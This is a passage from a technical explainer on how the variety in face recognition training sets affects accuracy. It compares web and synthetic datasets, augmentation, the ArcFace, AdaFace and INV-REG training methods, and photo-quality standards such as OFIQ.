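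The result for neckties shows why these figures are hard to interpret. Photos of people in ties had less than half the error rate of other photos, although a tight crop around the face leaves out most of a tie. The reason may be that people tend to wear ties on public occasions, where a photographer is likely to take a well-lit picture from the front. Terhörst and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt it, because the result passed their validity check. However, that check used random groups of photos of the same sizes, so it can reveal an effect of group size but not the influence of something that goes with ties, such as good lighting.

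The result for smiling is consistent with the finding that a change of expression lowers genuine scores. The study compared error rates within groups, so it matched smiling photos with other smiling photos, which look more alike than a smiling photo and a neutral one.

### What would count as harm

To test whether the lighting information found by a probe causes errors, researchers could find the direction the probe uses to read the light, subtract that part from every embedding, and measure both error rates again at the same threshold. If strangers in matching light produced fewer false matches and genuine pairs matched at least as often as before, the lighting information had been causing false matches. If neither rate changed, it had probably been harmless. If genuine pairs matched less often, the direction may also have carried information about identity, or the network may have been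 using the lighting information to recognise people.

As a control, the researchers should also remove a random direction that accounts for a similar amount of variation. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from removing lighting information or just from changing the spread of the scores. Deng and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment with unrecognisable faces, where the subtraction nearly halved false rejections.

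This kind of edit can miss shifts that differ from person to person. To detect them, researchers need photos of the same people in the same pose, with only the light or only the expression changed, and must count how many genuine pairs fall below the system's actual threshold.

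## How varied training images help, and which variety matters

If a network responds to lighting because particular people appeared under particular lighting in its training photos, the direct remedy is to change the photos. Photos of one person under many conditions train the network to give the same identity when the lighting changes. When many people are photographed under the same lighting, the network has to tell them apart by their faces.

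The two kinds of photo have to come together, as a small invented grid shows. A company wants to photograph Anna, Ben, Maya and Tom and has four kinds of light. With 16 photos it can fill the whole grid. With eight it might fill half of it, like this:

| | Window | Desk lamp | Ceiling tube | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | ● | ● | | |
| Ben | ● | ● | | |
| Maya | | | ● | ● |
| Tom | | | ● | ● |

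In the full grid, every light appears once with every person, so a program that measured only the light would name the right person 25 percent of the time, which is chance. In the half-empty grid, window light appears only with Anna or Ben, so the same program would be right 50 percent of the time.

The most useful training pairs show one person in two different lights or two people in the same light, because judging identity by the light gives the wrong answer. The next table gives the number of such pairs and adds a second way of taking eight photos, in which everyone is photographed only at the window and at the desk lamp.

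| Arrangement | Photos | Right name from the light alone | Pairs: same person, different light | Pairs: different people, same light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 16 | 25% | 24 | 24 |
| Half-empty, as above | 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Half-empty, window and desk lamp only | 8 | 25% | 4 | 12 |

Halving the photos as in the grid above removes five sixths of these pairs. Anna and Maya never share a light, so the network never has to tell them apart by their faces during training. (The experiment that split people into left-facing and right-facing groups had this layout.) The last arrangement gives no false clue, but it also doesn't show how a ceiling tube changes the look of a face. Real collections usually fall in between, with a few photos in the "wrong" cells. As the two-cue example showed, a few exceptions weaken a shortcut without removing it.

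### From the studio to the web

In a studio, photographers can deliberately capture each person under every combination of viewpoint and lighting. The Multi-PIE dataset shows 337 people from 15 viewpoints under 20 lighting conditions, according to *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022). It has more than 2,000 images per person, but too few people to teach a system much about how faces differ in general.

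Researchers therefore turned to celebrity photos from the web, which show many more people under uncontrolled conditions. Most of the figures below come from *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) and *DigiFace-1M* (Bae, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022). The count for WebFace4M, a collection still in use, comes from *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026).

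| Collection | People | Images | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 494,414 | 47 |
| VGGFace | 2,622 | 2.6 million | 1,000 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M | 85,000 | 5.8 million | 68 |
| MegaFace, training part | 672,057 | 4.7 million | 7 |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 3.31 million | 363 |
| WebFace4M | 205,990 | about 4 million | 19 |
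| WebFace260M | 4 million | 260 million | 65 |

The number of photos per person varies widely around these averages. CASIA-WebFace has two photos of some people and 804 of others. The averages also don't measure variety. *Dataset Augmentation for Pose and Lighting Invariant Face Recognition* (2017) points out that professional photographers took a large share of web photos, so the lighting is usually flattering and the subject often faces the camera. A hundred red-carpet pictures of an actor may fill only one or two cells of his row.

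Cao and colleagues built VGGFace2 to try to fix this. They started with 500,000 public figures and kept 9,244 whose names returned enough photos of a single person. They downloaded 1,000 images for each name, then 200 more from a search with "sideview" added and 200 from another with "very young" added. Later they removed about 1.5 million near-duplicates, more than a fifth of the images remaining at that point. Copies of one photo at different web addresses raise the image count per person without adding variation.

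Researchers trained the same network design, ResNet-50, on three collections of face images. They then fitted a simple classifier to some photos of each of 500 other people and measured how often it misnamed them. The error was 10.6 percent after training on VGGFace, 5.6 percent on MS-Celeb-1M and 3.9 percent on VGGFace2. VGGFace2 produced the lowest error even though MS-Celeb-1M has about ten times as many people and three times as many images.

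Varied pose and age may well explain why training on VGGFace2 gave lower error than training on MS-Celeb-1M, but the comparison favoured VGGFace2. The test photos came from the same searches as VGGFace2's training photos, including the searches for side views. MS-Celeb-1M also had no manual filtering, so photos labelled with the wrong name may account for part of its higher error.

A more recent comparison shows that a larger training collection can help with difficult photos. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained the same network with the same settings on CASIA-WebFace and on the larger WebFace4M.

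| Test | CASIA-WebFace | WebFace4M |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse (over- and under-exposed photos), accuracy | 68.5% | 79.8% |
| Hadrian (beards), accuracy | 77.8% | 87.5% |
| IJB-C, genuine pairs rejected at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 16.6% | 3.2% |

WebFace4M has fewer photos per person on average, so the improvement can't come from seeing more of each individual. It has about 20 times as many people, eight times as many images, and possibly cleaner labels. A network can apparently learn a good deal about exposure and beards from photos of many people, even with only about 19 photos of each.

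Growth beyond that helps less. *A Survey of Face Recognition* describes training on 10, 40, 70 and 100 percent of the people in WebFace42M, a cleaned part of WebFace260M. A small network designed for phones became more accurate as the share rose from 10 to 40 percent, for example from 98.73 to 98.99 percent accuracy on frontal-to-profile pairs, and then levelled off. A medium network levelled off at a 70 percent share. Only the largest network kept improving up to the full set, and its gains were slight.

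### Many people, or many photos of each

Collecting photos costs money, so developers have to choose between adding new people and adding photos of people already in the collection. In *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017), Bansal, Castillo and colleagues split each collection into halves with nearly equal numbers of images. One half held the people with the most photos, and the other held everyone else. For CASIA-WebFace, the first half had 1,738 people with about 142 photos each, and the second had 8,437 people with about 29 each.

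Bansal and colleagues split collections of web photos into halves, one with more people and the other with more photos per person, and trained networks on each. A fairly shallow network derived from AlexNet, trained on halves of CASIA-WebFace or UMDFaces, did better on all three test sets when trained on the half with more people. A much deeper network, ResNet-101, trained on halves of UMDFaces and MS-Celeb-1M, did better with more photos per person, but they tested it on only one benchmark, IJB-A, which mixes stills with video frames. The halves also contained different people, and the most photographed celebrities may differ from the rest in the range of their pictures as well as the number.

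Later experiments gave more weight to the number of people, up to a point. With 50,000 computer-generated images in total, *SynFace* (2021) reports that a set with more people scored 4.37 percentage points higher on LFW than one with more images per person. *A Survey of Face Recognition* describes the clearest test with real photos, in which a large network always trained on 800,000 images, divided in different ways. The scores are in percent:

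| People × photos of each | LFW | AgeDB (age gaps) | CFP-FP (frontal to profile) | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 80 | 99.37 | 95.73 | 93.67 | 88.14 |
| 40,000 × 20 | 99.70 | 97.43 | 95.91 | 94.14 |
| 80,000 × 10 | – | – | 92.41 | 92.47 |

Cutting the number of photos per person from 80 to 20 improved results on every test because the training set could include four times as many people. Cutting it further to 10 made results worse, most of all on pairs that match a frontal view with a profile, where they were worse than with 10,000 people. This is probably because ten web photos of a person often include no profile, so the network gets few examples of the same face from both angles.

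This conflicts with the finding that deep networks do better when trained on many photos of fewer people. But the two tests covered different ranges. One compared averages of about 67 and 35 photos per person in UMDFaces. The other went from 80 photos per person down to 10, and used several times as many images in total and a newer loss function. The best balance probably depends on the network and the budget, so these results don't establish 20 photos per person as a general rule.

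Training on many images of some people and a few images of many others can work better than using the same number for everyone. Bae and colleagues trained on 500,000 computer-generated images at a time and averaged accuracy over five test sets. Accuracy was 81.5 percent with 10,000 people and 50 images each, 81.6 percent with 100,000 people and five images each, and 83.0 percent when 4,000 people had 50 images and another 60,000 had five. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that a network can learn how conditions change a face from the people with many images, and learn from the rest how faces differ between people.

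Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) had earlier found evidence, reported in *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, that training on people with few photos lowers accuracy. They had collected 5 million photos of about 20,000 people for the company Megvii. When they added people to the training set in order, starting with the most photographed, accuracy on LFW peaked at 10,000 people and then fell. When they added people at random, accuracy kept rising up to 16,000 people, the most they tried.

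The survey tested the same question and found no such harm. It first cleaned WebFace42M and removed everyone with fewer than ten photos, then returned them to the training set in four steps. Accuracy stayed at about 99.3 percent on frontal-to-profile pairs and 97.5 percent on IJB-C, so the extra people didn't help either. Cleaner labels and better loss functions may have removed a problem that was real in 2015.

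Adding more photos also helps little if they come from the same few minutes. Bansal and colleagues compared about 140,000 still photos with the same number of video frames showing the same people. The network trained on frames did very badly because, they explain, a hundred consecutive frames, which show a person in nearly the same conditions, vary much less than a hundred separate photos.

However, frames helped when added to the stills. The network trained on the stills and about a million frames did best on every test. The network trained on stills alone came second when the test set consisted of stills, and the one trained on a million frames alone came second when the test set included video.

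### Varying one thing at a time

Computer-generated faces can show which kind of variety matters, whereas web collections differ in too many ways to do so. Bae and colleagues built their faces from 3D scans of 511 people who had consented, and rendered each artificial person with different cameras, expressions, surroundings and accessories. They then made several selections of 18 images for each of 10,000 artificial people, nearly removing one kind of variety while keeping the number of people and images the same. They trained networks on these selections and tested them on real photos. The percentages below show the networks' accuracy.

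| Each person's 18 images vary in | LFW | CFP-FP (pose) | CPLFW (pose) | AgeDB (age) | CALFW (age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.2 | 82.0 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| Everything except left-right angle | 93.4 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| Everything except up-down angle | 93.7 | 81.1 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Everything except accessories and hair colour, thickness and density | 93.5 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 73.1 | 73.8 |

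Removing variation in left-right angle from the training images lowered accuracy by 15 points on frontal-to-profile pairs but did not lower it on the two age tests. Removing variation in accessories and hair lowered accuracy by more than three points on both age tests but raised it slightly on the pose tests. Variety of one kind therefore did little for robustness of another kind, so collecting photos from every angle probably won't help much with changes such as beards.

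LFW scores barely reflected any of this. The score fell by less than one point when nearly all side views were removed from the training set, so a high LFW score is poor evidence that a training set is varied enough.

More variety between people did not always help. In a separate test with 1,200 artificial people, Bae and colleagues drew the skin from 50, 100, 150 or 200 scanned textures and found no meaningful difference. They think geometry, hair and surroundings already made the people distinct enough. They also ran no version with fixed lighting, so the table does not directly measure how much varied lighting contributes.

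They made the unusual choice to keep each artificial person's hairstyle the same in nearly all images, because most real people keep theirs and changing it made the task "unnecessarily difficult". In the grid's terms, they deliberately left one nuisance variable tied to identity. That may raise accuracy while people keep their hairstyles, but it also rewards the network for using hair, which makes errors more likely when someone shaves their head.

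### Changing photos by computation

Augmentation means making altered copies of a training photo and labelling them with the same person's name. The simplest kind flips, crops, blurs or brightens the picture. When Bae and colleagues trained networks on their rendered faces, average accuracy on the five test sets was 71.2 percent without augmentation and 75.8 percent with a mild version from an earlier system. Stronger changes to blur, noise, colour, contrast and compression raised it to 80.4 percent, and warping the picture raised it to 82.1 percent. Rendered faces are unnaturally clean, so augmenting real photographs would probably help less.

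These simple changes cover only some conditions. Brightening a photo imitates a stronger lamp, L in the brightness formula, but leaves the lamp where it was. Flipping a picture from left to right moves the light to the other side, but can't turn window light into light from a ceiling tube. If Maya's photos all have the lamp on the left, half of them will have it on the right after random flipping, and lamp direction will stop predicting her name. Flipping also mirrors her face, which matters little because faces are roughly symmetrical.

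Changing the pose takes a model of the head. Masi, Trãn and colleagues (2016), in *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces*, worked as follows:

1. Software located the landmarks on each face in CASIA-WebFace and used them to estimate the angle of the head.
2. It laid the photo over a generic 3D head, chosen at random from ten.
3. It turned this head and rendered three new views, at angles up to 75 degrees.
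4. It made one more copy with the mouth closed.

Each photo thus became five, and the collection grew from 494,414 to 2,472,070 images without adding any new people. Masi and colleagues report that a network trained on these images matched systems trained on millions of downloaded photos. They also rendered extra views of the faces at test time, so the training images account for only part of this result.

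A frontal photo shows little of the side of the head, so the method fills the gaps, partly by assuming the face is symmetrical. The original shadows also stay fixed to the face when the software turns it. *Dataset Augmentation for Pose and Lighting Invariant Face Recognition* proposes estimating each person's 3D shape and rendering the face under new light as well.

Another option is to train first on computer-generated faces and then on real ones. For *Analyzing and Reducing the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition* (2019), Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues generated a million face images, varying the lighting, expression and head angle (up to 90 degrees either way). They trained a FaceNet-type network on these images, then on all or part of CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for IJB-A, where it gives the share of same-person pairs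 accepted at a lenient false match rate of 1 in 10.

| Real photos used | Artificial faces first | Multi-PIE | LFW | IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 88.9 | 80.1 | 62.5 |
| 10% | no | 81.7 | 85.1 | 66.2 |
| 10% | yes | 91.3 | 91.8 | 83.4 |
| 25% | no | 83.6 | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| 25% | yes | 91.3 | 93.6 | 85.0 |
| 100% | no | 91.2 | 94.1 | 86.8 |
| 100% | yes | 93.3 | 95.8 | 90.6 |

Kortylewski and colleagues found that a network trained first on artificial faces and then on a quarter of the real photos did nearly as well as one trained on all the real photos alone. A network trained only on artificial faces beat one trained on a quarter of CASIA-WebFace when tested on Multi-PIE's studio photos, but it did far worse on LFW. They note that their artificial faces lacked facial hair, realistic skin detail and objects covering the face.

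The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the artificial faces also added a million images. Pre-training on a million frontal, evenly lit artificial faces would have shown how much of the gain came from quantity alone. The baseline was also modest, and a network that starts with 4 million real photos would have less to gain.

### When the variety changes the person

Some developers now want to stop using web photos altogether, mainly because the people in them never gave consent. Neural networks can generate any number of realistic faces, but identification systems trained on these faces long performed worse than those trained on real photos. Many researchers assumed the artificial sets lacked variety.

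Wu and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing five synthetic sets with CASIA-WebFace on nine attributes, including brightness, image quality, head angle, age, expression, glasses and beards. The synthetic sets varied about as much as the real one, and sometimes more. CASIA-WebFace had the second smallest variation in left-right head angle of the six, yet the network trained on it did best on frontal-to-profile pairs.

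They next checked whether the artificial people were distinct enough from one another. One set, HSFace10K, matched CASIA-WebFace on this measure, but the network trained on it still scored 2.79 points lower.

The remaining possible explanation was that the synthetic images did not keep each person's identity consistent. In several synthetic datasets, images labeled as one person seemed to show different people, sometimes of a different sex or race. When the generator turned a head to the side, it often changed the face too. Such images are effectively mislabeled. Training on them pushes the network to treat two different faces as the same person, so it learns to ignore some of the features that distinguish people.

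To measure the drift, Wu and colleagues used an existing face network to compute the average cosine similarity between each person and that person's images. All the synthetic sets scored lower than the real one. But a face network also gives lower scores when pose and light vary, so a set of near-identical images would look very consistent. The researchers therefore also asked volunteers to rate the groups of images that the network had scored as least alike. The volunteers also judged most synthetic sets less consistent than CASIA-WebFace.

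The exception was DigiFace, a collection by Bae and colleagues that uses 3D models to keep each person's face the same in every image. The network trained on it was still one of the weaker ones in the comparison. The people in DigiFace were the least distinct from one another, and rendered skin looks less real than generated skin. A training set therefore needs people who differ from one another as well as a consistent face for each person.

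#### How Vec2Face+ keeps the identity

The new generator, Vec2Face+, starts from an embedding instead of a description or a random picture. The researchers trained it on WebFace4M to turn the embedding of a photo back into a face. To invent a person, they draw a vector of 512 random numbers and keep it if its cosine similarity to the vector of every other invented person is at most 0.3. They then make small random changes to the vector to generate more images of the same person.

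These first images were mostly frontal and rather similar. One procedure then adjusts the numbers step by step until the face reaches a target angle and quality, which also changes other attributes. Another renders a profile directly from the positions of five facial landmarks. This second procedure preserves identity better at steep angles. It also produces 200,000 images in less than half an hour, while the first takes more than 20 hours. The two procedures produce 40 of the roughly 50 images per person in the finished sets.

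The added variety improved accuracy. With 10,000 people, the plain images gave 82.2 percent on frontal-to-profile pairs, and the final mixture gave 93.6 percent. Accuracy rose from 91.5 to 94.3 percent on AgeDB, but only from 98.7 to 99.4 percent on LFW. Variety therefore matters, but the analysis shows that it stops helping, and can hurt, when the face changes along with the pose.

| Training set | People | Images | Average accuracy on five test sets |
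|---|---|---|---|
| VFace10K (synthetic) | 10,000 | 0.5 million | 93.89% |
| VFace20K (synthetic) | 20,000 | 1 million | 94.60% |
| VFace100K (synthetic) | 100,000 | 4 million | 94.88% |
| VFace300K (synthetic) | 300,000 | 12 million | 94.93% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 10,575 | 0.49 million | 94.79% |
| WebFace4M (real) | 205,990 | 4 million | 97.23% |

Wu and colleagues describe this as the first time a synthetic set has beaten CASIA-WebFace on this average. The margin is tiny and required at least eight times as many images. Tripling the set from 4 to 12 million images added 0.05 points. On frontal-to-profile pairs, even the largest synthetic set scored 94.8 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for CASIA-WebFace. The gap to WebFace4M, a real collection similar in size to VFace100K, was still more than two points.

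Training on the largest synthetic set worked about as well as training on CASIA-WebFace on Eclipse, which tests exposure (69.4 against 68.5 percent), but worse on Hadrian, which tests beards (72.4 against 77.8 percent). Training on WebFace4M did far better than either on both tests. Synthetic training also left larger gaps between demographic groups. On one test balanced for pose, quality and brightness, the network trained on the synthetic VFace10K recognised 93 percent of genuine pairs of Asian men but 82 percent of those of Asian women, while the one trained on CASIA-WebFace recognised about 99 percent for both groups.

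Networks trained on synthetic images were also poor at telling identical twins apart. By the researchers' count, only one of 11 synthetic sets produced a network that beat random guessing, and it scored 50.15 percent. On 6,000 pairs, that is nine more correct answers than half, a difference that chance could easily produce. Networks trained on real photographs scored higher, with 54.2 percent for CASIA-WebFace and 64.2 percent for WebFace4M.

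Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rule for inventing people, which requires each invented person to differ clearly from every other. The sets therefore contain no siblings, twins, or parents with their children. A network can tell everyone in them apart by coarse differences, so training does little to make it learn fine ones. This explanation is untested, but it suggests an addition to the grid principle, which is that the people shown under the same lighting should include some who look alike. Such training pairs might help more than any number of dissimilar people in cases like the phone that opened for its owner's ten-year-old son.

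### Correct names and the right conditions

Real collections also contain wrong names. Cao and colleagues found one person listed twice, as "Will I Am" and "William James Adams". They also found couples and band members who always appear in public together, so a search for one returns photos of both. An automatic filter trained on such photos can't separate the two people, because the companion appears under the name as reliably as the person it belongs to, so human annotators had to separate them.

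Bansal and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 2, 5 or 10 percent of the photos in two collections to see how much harm wrong names do. Networks trained on clean labels mostly did best. The loss in accuracy was fairly small when few labels were wrong, but accuracy on still images always fell at 10 percent. On the IJB-A test, some mislabelling seemed to help. The researchers guess that this is because the test includes poor video frames, in which people may hardly resemble themselves, and these act like wrong labels. The added errors were random, however, whereas a generator that changes the face whenever the head turns makes its errors in the images meant to teach the network about pose.

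A system trained on a large, clean collection can still fail on different people and conditions. The Megvii system of Zhou and colleagues reached 99.50 percent accuracy on LFW, above the human score at the time. They then tested it on Chinese photos collected offline and meant to imitate a real security check. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, it accepted only 66 percent of genuine pairs.

The two percentages measure different things, and part of the drop comes from the strict threshold. LFW's standard test has 6,000 pairs, too few to measure a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, so the system might also have scored much worse on web celebrities at that threshold. But human volunteers solved about 90 percent of the failed cases, so most of those photos did contain enough information.

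Zhou and colleagues put many of the failures down to age, both between two photos of one person and between people. Their 5 million web photos showed mostly young, smiling, made-up celebrities. More photos of the same kind would have added little, since the missing cells of the grid were ordinary faces at different ages. (The best algorithms in NIST's tests now handle long age gaps well.)

A developer can look for these gaps before training. Software can estimate the head angle, brightness and expression in each photo, and the developer can check how much these vary for each person, since figures for the whole collection would hide gaps for individuals. If a simple program can guess who is in a photo from these estimates alone, as it could from the light in the half-empty grid, the conditions are still tied to identity. The developer can also compare the estimates with those for sample photos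 from the door, phone or border gate where the system will be used, to find which conditions are missing. Gaps in age are harder to fix than the others because nobody can take new photos of an employee as she looked ten years ago.

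## Remedies other than more varied training images

Developers who can't collect more varied photos can still change how they train the network on the photos they have. People who run a finished system usually can't retrain it, but they can control how it photographs and enrols users.

### What an angular margin requires

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, started from the classifier that sits on top of the network during training. It stores one list of weights for each person, which acts as a centre for that person's embeddings. They scaled every embedding and every centre to length 1, so that only the angle θ between them counts. If θ_y is the angle to the right person's centre and θ_j the angle to someone else's, the cross-entropy loss for one photo is

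loss = −log [ e^(s cos θ_y) / (e^(s cos θ_y) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j)) ]

The sum runs over all the other people, and s is a fixed number, 64 in the experiments. ArcFace replaces cos θ_y with cos(θ_y + m), where the margin m is 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. Without the margin, the right name scores highest when θ_y is smaller than every θ_j. Adding the margin means θ_y has to be smaller by at least 28.6 degrees.

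Suppose a training set contains only two people, Maya and Tom, and a photo of Maya lies 40 degrees from her centre and 60 degrees from Tom's. Without the margin, the loss is practically zero and training leaves the photo where it is. ArcFace adds a margin of 28.6 degrees to the 40, which makes 68.6. This is more than the 60 degrees to Tom, and the loss is 8.7. Training therefore keeps pulling Maya's photos together long after the network can identify them correctly.

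Deng, Guo and colleagues measured the effect with a ResNet-50 trained on CASIA-WebFace. "No margin" is the formula above.

| | No margin | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Average angle between a training photo and its person's average | 50.5° | 38.5° |
| The same for new people (LFW) | 34.0° | 28.1° |
| Angle from one new person to the nearest other (LFW) | 65.6° | 66.6° |
| Accuracy, frontal to profile (CFP-FP) | 89.8% | 95.6% |
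| Accuracy, age gaps (AgeDB) | 88.7% | 95.2% |

For people not in the training data, ArcFace's margin tightened each person's cluster by six degrees but moved the clusters apart by only one. The accuracy gains look large partly because scaling all vectors to length 1 had made the network less accurate. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy without the scaling, ArcFace gained 1.2 points on CFP-FP and 2.8 on AgeDB.

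The loss depends only on labels and angles, so shared lighting can lower it just as well as a shared face. In the two-part embedding, with a share a for identity and b for the condition, suppose the lamp is always on the left in Maya's photos and on the right in Tom's. All of Maya's photos then coincide and lie 90 degrees from Tom's, whatever a and b are, so the loss is the same for a network that measures only faces and one that measures only lamps. If the two people look alike, a loss that requires a wider angle than their faces provide favors using the lighting. With a cosine similarity of 0.6 between their identity vectors, their faces alone put them 53 degrees apart, while an embedding that is half lighting puts them 73 degrees apart.

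This changes once Maya appears equally often in both lights. Her photos then lie 30 degrees from her centre if b is 0.5 and 13 degrees if b is 0.1, so the only way to tighten her cluster is to reduce the light's share. ArcFace can make better use of variation among a person's photos, but it can't add variation that the training images lack. Deng, Guo and colleagues found that even in a model trained on 5.8 million images, differences in pose and age clearly widened the angles between photos of the same person.

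### Giving poor photos less weight

Some training photos are too blurred or dark to show who is in them. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) points out that a network can only guess the identity in such photos, so their loss stays high and they keep influencing training. The network may then reduce the loss by using clothing colour or image resolution instead of the face.

AdaFace adjusts the margin to the quality of the photo. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before scaling, which tends to be shorter for poor images. On 1,534 training images, this length had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard measure of image quality. The method converts the length to a number q between −1 (poor) and 1 (clear), relative to the other photos in the batch, and replaces cos θ_y with

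cos(θ_y − mq) − m(q + 1), with m = 0.4

At q = −1 this is the same as ArcFace. The margin also changes how strongly each photo affects the weights, by multiplying the usual factor 1 − p. The multipliers follow from the slope of the formula:

| | Photo 40° from its centre | Photo 80° from its centre |
|---|---|---|
| Poor photo (q = −1) | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| Clear photo (q = 1) | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Difficult photos get a larger multiplier than easy ones when the image is clear, since they probably contain something the network has yet to learn. Easy photos get the larger multiplier when image quality is poor.

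On IJB-B, which mixes good photos with poor video frames, a model trained on MS1MV2 with the ArcFace loss accepted 94.25 percent of genuine pairs at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, and one trained with the AdaFace loss accepted 95.67 percent. When the training set was WebFace4M, the results were closer, at 95.75 percent for ArcFace and 96.03 percent for AdaFace. Changing the training set therefore improved the ArcFace result about as much as switching to the AdaFace loss did.

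AdaFace's new loss doesn't account for all of its gain. Kim and colleagues also cropped, blurred or recoloured some of the training photos. Without these changes, AdaFace scored 40.95 on a set of low-quality tests, and the rival loss CurricularFace scored 41.00. With them, AdaFace rose to 41.82 and CurricularFace fell slightly. The benefit seems to come mostly from training the network on damaged copies without fitting it to those too degraded to identify.

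The AdaFace paper names mislabelled photos as a weakness, because the method treats a sharp picture under the wrong name as a difficult but useful example. Its formula also does nothing to stop the network from learning to recognise Anna by the window, since her photos there are perfectly clear.

### Searching for groups on which the network fails

In *Invariant Feature Regularization for Fair Face Recognition*, Ma, Yue and colleagues (2023) tried to stop the network from relying on the shortcut. They used the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, in which most people are Caucasian and most are men. A network trained on it in the usual way was more than 10 percent less accurate on non-Caucasian people and 5 percent less accurate on women.

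The researchers trace part of the problem to hair. The photos of each non-Caucasian person tended to be less varied and often showed a single hairstyle, so hair helped to tell these people apart during training. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's output highlighted features such as the eyes and nose for both groups, but also the hair for non-Caucasian people. The network also failed to match some photos of the same person with different hairstyles. Hairstyle was confounded with identity, as lighting was in the half-empty grid of people and lights.

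Ma and colleagues draw the problem as a diagram with three arrows. X is the image, Y is the identity and D is a demographic attribute.

- X → Y is the link the network should learn, from the face in the image to the person.
- D → X means that the attribute affects what the image looks like.
- D → Y means that some trait typical of the group's photos, such as an unchanging hairstyle, helps to predict the name.

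The last two arrows form a "backdoor path", X ← D → Y, which connects the image to the name without going through the face. The arrow from D to Y is a property of the photo collection, since the people themselves change their hairstyles. Collecting equal numbers of photos from every group wouldn't remove this arrow if each person still had only one hairstyle in the photos.

Their method, INV-REG, relies on the idea that a cue which really identifies people should work equally well in any subset of them. Hair works among people who never change it in their photos and misleads among people who do. Nobody has to label the groups, because the procedure searches for them:

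1. Train the network normally for one pass through the photos.
2. Freeze the network, and find the division of the people into two subsets that makes its embeddings perform most unequally.
3. Train the network further, with a penalty for unequal performance on this division and on any found earlier.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are three divisions.

The search looks for the division that maximises

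L₁ + L₂ + λ · Var(L₁, L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ measure how badly the embeddings group photos by person within each subset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Losses of 1 and 3 have the same sum as losses of 2 and 2, but a higher variance.

The training step then minimises a different expression, summed over the subsets:

Σ [ Lₖ + λ (dLₖ/dw)² ], at w = 1

Here Lₖ is an ordinary face loss, such as ArcFace, on subset k, and w is a number that multiplies all the network's scores. If the slope dLₖ/dw is zero, making the scores larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that subset. A network that relies on hair will tend to be underconfident where hair is reliable and overconfident where it isn't, so the slopes have opposite signs. Relying less on hair brings both slopes closer to zero.

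The main test used MFR, which contains 1.6 million photos of 242,000 non-celebrities. The table gives the percentage of same-person photo pairs that a ResNet-100 accepted at a fixed false match rate (FMR).

| Group | ArcFace | ArcFace with INV-REG |
|---|---|---|
| African | 79.12 | 81.76 |
| Caucasian | 87.18 | 89.16 |
| South Asian | 85.50 | 87.64 |
| East Asian | 55.81 | 59.20 |
| Average | 76.90 | 79.44 |

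Every group improved, but the difference between the Caucasian and East Asian groups fell only from 31.4 to 30.0 points.

The average gain of 2.5 points may also slightly overstate the benefit, because the ArcFace network in this comparison was a published model trained by other researchers. When Ma and colleagues trained both versions themselves with a ResNet-50, the average rose by 1.6 points, from 73.43 to 75.03. Replacing the discovered divisions with known race and gender labels gave 74.84, so the discovered divisions worked at least as well as the labels.

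The first division separated men from women, and the third may have followed hair texture. Heat maps from later stages of training highlighted the hair less and the face more. These maps suggest that the network came to rely less on hair, but they only show where its output is sensitive in a few example images, and a region can be highlighted without causing any errors. A proper test would change only the hairstyle in many photos and count the lost matches before and after INV-REG. On DigiFace, acceptance rose from 64.3 to 67.6 percent, but the dataset's artificial people rarely change their hairstyle, so the gain is weak evidence about hair.

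INV-REG has a further limit for lighting and expression, because it always puts all of a person's photos in the same subset. It therefore can't separate one person's smiling photos from their neutral ones, though it can separate people who change their hair from people who don't. In a breakdown by attribute, smiling was one of the attributes that barely improved. Ma and colleagues suggest that smiles are common across so many people that the network had learned no bias from them in the first place.

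### Controlling the photograph

If everyone faces the camera with a neutral expression in even light, the network has little variation to handle. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 (2025) defines measures for checking this automatically, including separate ones for even lighting, under-exposure, over-exposure, sharpness, head pose, open eyes, a closed mouth and a neutral expression. According to its introduction, many agencies photograph people with cameras that can't detect a face and check the picture only later, so a retake may come hours or days afterwards.

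OFIQ, the open-source software from the German government project, implements the standard. *Biometric Sample Quality* (Busch, 2024) describes how it works. The software finds 98 landmarks on the face and computes each measure from them or from the pixels. To decide whether a mouth is closed, for example, it divides the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the eyes to the chin. The person can then learn what to correct before the next picture. OFIQ also uses a face network to compute an overall score that predicts how well the photo will match.

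Testers judge a photo-quality score by discarding the photos it rates worst and measuring how far the false non-match rate falls among the rest. If 2 of 100 pairs of photos of the same person fail to match, a perfect score would let testers bring the rate to zero by discarding those two pairs, while discarding pairs at random would leave it near 2 percent. Busch reports that OFIQ did best in NIST's test of this kind. In a preliminary test by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, OFIQ predicted matching accuracy significantly better than the matching vendor's own quality tool, according to Biometric Update's *eu-LISA takes on maintenance responsibilities for OFIQ*.

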